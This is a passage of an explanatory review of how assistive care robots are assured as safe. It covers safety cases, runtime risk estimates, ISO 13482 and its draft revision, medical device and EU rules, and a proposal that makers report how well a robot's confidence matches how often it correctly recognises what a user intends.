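|---|---|
| Hazardous scenario | She is seated and doesn't intend to stand, and the robot starts to lift |
| Safety requirement | While she is seated, the robot shall pull with no more than 30 newtons unless her feet are bearing weight and she has confirmed |
| Design measures | Confirmation rule, force limit, independent monitor, and a fallback for each part of the lift |
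| Test evidence | Calibration at high confidence for each group of users; deliberate wrong starts with volunteers in a harness; faults introduced into the monitor; interrupted lifts |
| Claim | The risk from unwanted lifts is acceptably low for these users, chairs and rooms |

In SACE, the top-level safety requirements describe behaviour that someone could observe from outside the robot, not internal parts such as the recogniser. Engineers derive the requirements for each part from these, so they can replace the recogniser without changing how the robot must behave towards its user.

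SACE doesn't define "sufficiently safe", and its discussion of driverless cars shows how hard that is to do. The UK Law Commission asked the public whether such a car should be as safe as a careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver, and no option won a majority. Deciding how safe a robot should be compared with a human carer is no easier, and the law settles only part of the question. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Paterson, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) proposes arguing about safety alongside other ethical issues such as privacy. That would suit a robot that needs a camera in the bedroom to lift someone safely.

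### Checking the risk while the robot works

A safety case relies on predictions made before the robot meets its user. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to update some of those predictions during use. It models dressing as a Markov chain, a fixed set of states with a probability for each move between them. The ten states include normal dressing, a possible snag, asking the person for help, and giving up. The requirements include a less than 10% chance of giving up and at least a 90% chance of finishing.

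The robot starts with an estimate of each probability and adjusts it as evidence comes in:

new estimate = c ÷ (c + k) × starting estimate + k ÷ (c + k) × observed rate

Here k is the number of observations and c is the weight of the starting estimate. Recent events count more than old ones in the observed rate. Suppose the robot expects the wearer to free a snag 80% of the time, c is 10, and she succeeds in half of the next ten attempts. The new estimate is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.65. The robot puts the new estimates into formulas that engineers worked out in advance, which takes very little computing. If a risk exceeds its limit, the robot moves more gently or stops.

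The objection to such methods is that they rely on estimated probabilities, even if the mathematics is exact. In the dressing trials described earlier, the robot cleared 20 of 23 severe snags by itself, a failure rate of 13%. With so few snags, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 34%. If a severe snag occurred in half of all dressings, the estimated chance of the robot giving up would be 6.5%, well within the limit, but the true chance could be as high as 17%.

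The model can also be wrong. In this one, every undetected snag ends with the robot giving up, but a real robot may keep pulling because it has detected nothing that would make it stop.

The formulas can also fail outside the range they were made for. One calculates the risk of an undetected snag from two probabilities and holds the others constant. If the probability of detecting a possible snag is 0.9 and the probability of continuing to watch it is 0.3, the calculated risk is −0.78, which is impossible. A robot that updated its estimates during use would need a check that they were still consistent with each other.

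In this study, Rafiq and colleagues tested the formulas by calculation, without dressing anyone. They acknowledge that the model doesn't fully capture the robot's physical movements. For now, the method is better suited to making a robot more cautious than to justifying a higher force limit.

### Planning around people without relying on predictions

Predictions of human behaviour are less critical in another York project. *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) describes software that plans a mobile robot's route through a home as it fetches things and helps with a meal. The software represents the home as a network of places and paths. Each path has a length, a level of risk and a probability that the robot will get through.

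Suppose the direct path to the kitchen passes close to a woman at the counter and has a 90% chance of success. A detour has two sections, each with a 99% chance of success, so the chance of completing both is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. The robot may choose the detour even though it is longer. The software also predicts where the woman will walk and treats paths near her predicted route as riskier.

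The robot uses these predictions mainly to avoid delays. If she moves unexpectedly, its onboard sensors and safety mechanisms still have to prevent a collision. When no route is safe enough, the robot can wait until the way is clear or ask her to move. When tested in a home-like setting, a TIAGo robot completed its tasks and kept a safe distance even when the person didn't move as predicted.

With this division of work, a wrong prediction usually causes a delay rather than an injury. For frail users, the weaker part of the plan is asking them to move, because stepping aside with a walking frame could be riskier than letting the robot wait. The armchair robot can't separate prediction from safety as completely, because it has to touch the person to help her. But it can use a prediction to get into position, then wait for firmer evidence before it pulls.

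### Who looks for the flaws?

A safety case can also encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. The team that writes it usually wants to put the robot into use and has to argue that the robot is safe. Team members may add another successful test instead of looking for a user for whom the robot is unsafe.

The York methods partly address this. SACE calls for someone independent of the design work to review the design, and suggests a reviewer from another organisation when the risk is high. Engineers also have to give a separate argument for why they trust key parts of the case, such as the list of hazards. In AMLAS, the people who gather verification data should try to make the component fail.

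A reviewer who reads only the finished argument may still accept its assumptions. The armchair team could reduce that risk by writing down in advance which results would make it withdraw the claim, such as any volunteer leaving the seat after a deliberate wrong start. It could also pay a second group, including carers, to argue that the robot is unsafe.

Even a well-reviewed safety case can go out of date. SACE covers work done before a robot enters service and leaves safety management during use to other processes. If the woman has a stroke, or replaces her armchair with one ten centimetres lower, the robot may be working outside the conditions the engineers tested. They would need to recheck its recogniser, force limits and fallback before it lifted her again.

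## What do standards and law require?

The rules a care robot must meet depend largely on what its maker says it is for. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2019) illustrates this with exoskeletons in its guide to ISO 13482, the main safety standard for personal care robots. The same exoskeleton is a medical robot if it makes up for a patient's disability, but a "physical assistant robot" if a care worker wears it to help move a patient.

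| Stated purpose of the exoskeleton | Category | Main rules in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Helping someone walk after a stroke | Medical robot | Medical device law, plus relevant machinery safety requirements |
| Helping a care worker move a patient | Physical assistant robot | Machinery law, with ISO 13482 as a voluntary standard |
| Helping a factory worker fit car doors | Industrial robot | Machinery law, with other voluntary standards |

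Under ISO's guide, a robot that serves drinks and also dispenses a patient's medication must meet both medical and machinery standards. The guide lists robots that move patients between bed and wheelchair as medical. A companion robot that makes no medical claims is a consumer product, and general product safety law covers whatever more specific laws do not.

These categories are harder to tell apart in old age, because an 85-year-old's weak legs may be a disability or just part of ageing. When a robot fits more than one type, ISO's guide lets the manufacturer choose, so a company may be able to avoid the medical rules by describing its product as a walking aid for tired legs. *A Taxonomy of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications of Wearable Robots* argues that wearable robots will probably have to meet EU medical rules whatever their purpose. But the legal article it relies on covers only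 devices with both a medical and a non-medical purpose.

### Wrong decisions and physical contact under ISO 13482

ISO published the current edition of ISO 13482 in 2014. It covers robots that fetch things, assist the body or carry people, but not medical devices. Compliance is voluntary, but *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from BSI, the UK's national standards body, warns that a court could use the standard as a benchmark after a serious incident.

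The standard requires makers to reduce the chance of a wrong decision and to limit the harm if the robot makes one. BSI's example is a robot that carries people, which should check that its passenger is seated correctly before moving. The armchair robot's rule about feet bearing weight has the same purpose.

Under ISO's guide, the manufacturer is fully responsible for what the robot does autonomously, and a user who operates it as intended is not responsible for harm caused by its decisions. For example, if a woman leans towards her glasses and the robot lifts her, the manufacturer can't blame any resulting harm on her movement.

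The guide separates physical contact that the maker intended from contact it did not. Intended contact should cause no pain or discomfort, and the robot needs a controlled way to begin and end it. The robot should avoid unintended contact, such as a collision. An unwanted lift fits neither category well, because the maker intended the robot's arm to pull on the person, but the person didn't want it to.

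ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) gives makers few numbers to work with. ISO notes that no complete, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from impacts existed when the standard was published. It also tells makers to consider whether figures in some of the other standards it refers to, such as how fast parts of the body approach a machine, suit elderly people.

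Makers rate each risk themselves. The example in ISO's guide combines the severity of the injury, how often people are exposed, how likely the event is, and whether the person could notice and get out of the way. A frail woman in an armchair can't step back from a slow robot arm as a healthy adult can, so the same arm should get a higher risk rating in her home. The maker has to improve the design first, add safeguards second, and use warnings only for the risk that remains.

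The guide illustrates this with a 150-kilogram robot that fetches and carries for older people at home. Its top speed is only one metre per second, but it counts as high-risk because of its size and weight. The maker reduces the risk partly by ruling out its use with knives and very hot objects. These limits work in theory, but an older person who wants a fresh cup of tea may forget them.

*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) explains that safety functions such as force control also need a rating for how often they fail dangerously. However, this rating isn't designed to include a recogniser's misreadings.

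Tests of robots' decisions are the least developed part. ISO (2020) published a 79-page set of test methods for the standard. About a dozen pages cover whether a robot stays upright while travelling, and about one covers the reliability of its decisions, where the only test listed is for identifying objects. A robot that recognised a cup every time could pass without anyone checking whether it can identify who wants the cup. ISO also cautioned that few laboratories could run the tests and that nobody had evaluated them broadly.

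Delgado Bellamy and colleagues' more basic objection is that the standards assume a robot's actions are known in advance. They also argue that the emergency stops the standards often recommend could hurt someone who is halfway into a sleeve or relying on the robot for balance. ISO's guide partly addresses these objections by allowing a robot to reach a safe state in ways other than stopping, such as slowing down.

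### The replacement for the 2014 edition

ISO has been working on a second edition for several years. National standards bodies voted on ISO's draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), between August and November 2024. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. The 2014 edition remains current until the new one is published.

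The draft drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds others on cybersecurity and data protection. Its chapter on wearable robots is much fuller and covers hazards including assistive forces, pushing a joint beyond its range, and "unharmonized and uncoordinated motion". The last of these looks closest to the critical errors in the artificial-leg experiments, where the knee's action did not match what its wearer was doing.

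The draft has a clause on autonomous decisions, including a part on verification. But the clause's title refers to decisions and actions in general, and no heading in the draft mentions intention, confidence or calibration. The draft also defines "allowed contact" as contact that the manufacturer permits, regardless of whether the person wants to be touched.

The standard continues to exclude medical devices, but it will still cover a robot with several purposes if one of them is non-medical. DIN's *Robotics*, the German project page for the new edition, describes the same non-medical scope for the European version.

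### Is a certificate enough where residents have dementia?

Thomessen (2024) argues in *How to Manage the Safety of Service Robots* that a robot certified as safe for a shop or restaurant will not be safe enough among nursing-home residents with impaired cognition.

His reason is that ordinary robot safety relies partly on how people behave. A factory can train its workers, give them protective clothing and forbid them to climb over fences. If someone ignores the rules, the risk assessment doesn't have to cover the consequences. A nursing home can't train a resident with dementia or hold her responsible for her behaviour. She may lean on the robot just as it starts to move, panic when it surprises her, or hit it. Its sensors may also miss her walking stick, and any fall can break her hip.

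Thomessen proposes a second risk assessment for each home, covering residents' physical and mental impairments, sudden illness, how they perceive the robot, and unexpected behaviour. He accepts that some risk will remain unless staff switch the robot off, so he wants insurance to pay for care after an accident.

The argument is persuasive about certificates but less so about the standard itself. ISO 13482 covers users "irrespective of age or capability", and according to ISO's guide, identical robots pose different risks to different groups of users. A maker who followed that advice would already have to consider a resident who leans on the robot. The problem is that the residents of a home may differ from the users the maker assessed. Thomessen, who works for a robotics company, reports no accidents or trials, so his paper can't show how often this mismatch leads to harm. Insurance would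 help pay for injuries such as a broken hip, but it wouldn't stop the robot from misreading other residents.

*Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) found that the 2014 standard does not appear to address psychological and emotional safety. The draft revision has a clause on mental stress but still mainly covers human safety in general. The slow loss of confidence after repeated unwanted help would also be hard to detect in a laboratory test.

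### Medical robots and "use error"

Medical device makers generally manage risk using the standard ISO 14971. They identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep collecting evidence after the device goes on sale. The standard leaves the acceptable level of risk to the maker. Makers can list a misread intention as a hazard, but ISO 14971 sets no maximum error rate for an intention recogniser.

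Medical standards also use the term "use error" for something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result the maker didn't intend or the user didn't expect. The term fits a carer who presses the wrong button, but not the woman who reached for her glasses, because she made no mistake. If investigators class her accident as use error, the maker may improve the instructions when the recogniser needed better training data. Regulators do use this label for exoskeletons, as in the Atalante X recall.

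*Robot-Aided Systems for Improving the Assessment of Upper Limb Spasticity* identifies IEC 80601-2-78 (2019) as a relevant standard for rehabilitation robots. The standard covers basic safety and "essential performance", meaning a function whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. If the maker of a powered walking brace decides that recognising the wearer's next step is essential, it has to set limits for that function and test them. A maker that relies on a force limit to make wrong guesses harmless might reasonably decide that this function is not essential.

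IEC's *Functional performance criteria for AAL robots used in connected home environment* (2025) is a standard for robots that support independent living at home (AAL means "active assisted living"). It covers monitoring, reminders, emergency alarms and help with moving about. IEC wrote it because existing performance standards did not focus on the people these robots assist. But it excludes medical uses and safety, and its clause on test methods is less than a page long. Its contents list has entries for reliability and alarms but none for false alarms or misunderstood requests.

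### US rules for powered exoskeletons

The United States has more specific rules for powered leg exoskeletons. In 2015, the FDA put them in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, with "special controls" that every maker must follow. The rule, reproduced in part in LegalFix's *Powered lower extremity exoskeleton*, covers only prescription devices worn over paralysed or weakened limbs for medical purposes.

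Makers of powered leg exoskeletons must verify and validate the software, analyse its hazards, and test the accuracy of the device's features and safeguards. They must also run clinical tests and train the user, clinician and companion. According to FindLaw's *Powered lower extremity exoskeleton*, the information supplied with the device must summarise the clinical results, including adverse events, how much supervision people had, and the terrain they walked on.

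An exoskeleton that recognises its wearer's intention would presumably need an accuracy test for that feature, but the rule doesn't require the maker to check whether the device is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. Makers bring most new models to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an older one, and FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists nine such clearances. That comparison is little help in judging recognition errors if the older model moved only when someone pressed a button.

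US makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. If a robot lurches and frightens someone into giving up walking, the incident would probably never appear in the database of these reports.

### Three EU laws about to change

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires certain autonomous machines to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", for example through words, gestures or body movements, and to communicate their planned actions. A care robot can hardly respond appropriately to someone it has misread, but the regulation does not specify how often the robot must correctly judge what a person wants.

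The regulation also requires some autonomous machines to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, but only where software performs a safety function. Engineers who make safety depend on force limits and monitors rather than on recognition, as advised, may therefore build a safer robot that is not legally required to log its misreadings. Outside checks are likewise compulsory when a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function.

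The AI Act places further duties on "high-risk" systems, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices that already need an outside check.

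Intention recognition might fall under the earlier date. The Act's list includes emotion recognition, defined as inferring people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which can include how someone moves. Read literally, this could cover a robot that infers from a woman's gaze and hand movements that she wants her tea. But the Act's examples are all emotions, such as sadness and embarrassment, and it excludes simple detection of gestures. A robot that infers loneliness from someone's face is a much clearer case than one that predicts what someone will reach for.

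Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well it works for the groups it is meant for. Those descriptions could reveal a recogniser that works for most users but fails those with a tremor. But a maker could satisfy this duty with an accuracy figure that doesn't show whether the robot can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Makers must report serious incidents, but not ordinary misreadings.

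The third law is the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. To decide whether a robot was defective, a court considers the safety people are entitled to expect, taking into account the needs of the group the product is for. A manufacturer that sells a walker to frail people therefore can't defend it by showing that it is safe for stronger people.

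An injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This gives makers a reason to keep good records of what the robot inferred. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not badgering or embarrassment alone.

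### Schemes in China, Japan and South Korea

China is subsidising care robots, but who is liable for their errors remains unsettled. *养老机器人谁来买单？* (*Securities Daily*, 2026) reports that Xi'an pays 20% of the price of products such as powered exoskeletons, up to 2,000 yuan. Shanghai pays half the rent of a care robot for residents aged 75 and over, and 70% for those on low incomes, up to 3,000 yuan a year. One Hangzhou company's exoskeleton has class II medical approval and costs over 100,000 yuan, so most buyers are institutions. Another brand sells one designed for older people for 6,099 yuan.

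None of the subsidy terms *Guangming Daily* describes depends on how often a device misreads its user. Yet the newspaper's 2026 article *从能用到好用，养老机器人还要迈几道坎* reports that some companion robots recognise 95% of speech in the laboratory but less than 60% in nursing homes, where dialects, unclear speech and background noise make recognition harder. In one home, a fall-detection radar raised so many false alarms that carers made more than ten trips a night, and some people eventually unplugged it. The article doesn't name the robots or the home, but frequent false alarms are to be expected when real falls are rare.

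A 2026 commentary in the state newspaper *People's Daily Overseas Edition*, *给“机器人进家”多点耐心*, calls for China to settle in advance who is responsible when a robot misses a fall or delays help by misjudging a situation. It also calls on companies to disclose what their robots can't do and to keep a one-button shutdown. These proposals are not legally binding.

Since April 2024, Japan's care-insurance system has paid extra to care homes that use monitoring devices or similar technology, provided they run a committee on residents' safety and submit data each year. The data include residents' wellbeing and staff overtime, but not false alarms. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, which includes medical devices, but it doesn't set a calibration test either.

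### Should the rules demand calibrated confidence?

None of the laws described here requires a maker to show that a robot's confidence matches how often it is right, or to report recognition errors that don't injure anyone. Neither requirement appears in the published scopes and contents lists of the robot standards.

There is a good argument for adding a calibration requirement. If a robot acts whenever its confidence is above 90%, its safety depends on how accurate that 90% is, and a buyer can't check it. The Chinese nursing homes discovered how poorly their robots recognised speech only after installing them. There is also a precedent in road safety, where ISO (2022) covers hazards that arise because a driving system doesn't perform well enough, rather than because a part has failed. Misreading a person's intention is usually a hazard of this kind.

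Makers could reasonably object that calibration is the wrong thing to regulate. A useless recogniser can still be perfectly calibrated, and a company could choose the confidence bins that make its product look best calibrated. Some robots don't use confidence estimates, and others are safe because they pull too gently to hurt anyone. If a robot only asks "Tea or pills?" and waits for a button press, requiring calibration data would add cost without protecting anybody.

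Reporting every error is difficult because someone has to establish what the person wanted, and a person with dementia may not be able to say. A complete log of errors would also be an intimate record of the person's movements, speech and habits. And if regulators compared makers by the number of errors they reported, the company that looked hardest for errors would appear to have the worst robot.

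These objections count against a single calibration score for every care robot, but not against a narrower rule. If a robot uses confidence to decide whether to apply force or call for help, the rule could require its maker to publish two figures at the threshold the robot uses: how often it is right when it acts, and how often it fails to act when someone needs it to. The maker should measure both among the people the robot is sold to, and report separate results for groups such as people who have a tremor or use a walking frame.

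The first figure is easy to collect. If 95% of 300 proposed lifts are wanted, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. Ten homes with ten lifts a day could supply 300 lifts in three days, although engineers would need more homes to learn how the robot performs with new users. Missed assists are harder to count because the robot does nothing at those moments, so a carer or a camera would have to record them.

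A button marked "I didn't want that" would be a first step toward tracking errors in daily use. With the user's consent, the robot could store a few seconds of data around each press, and the maker could report the number of presses to the regulator without sending the recordings. The totals would be too low because some users would never press the button, but a sudden rise after a software update would still be worth investigating.
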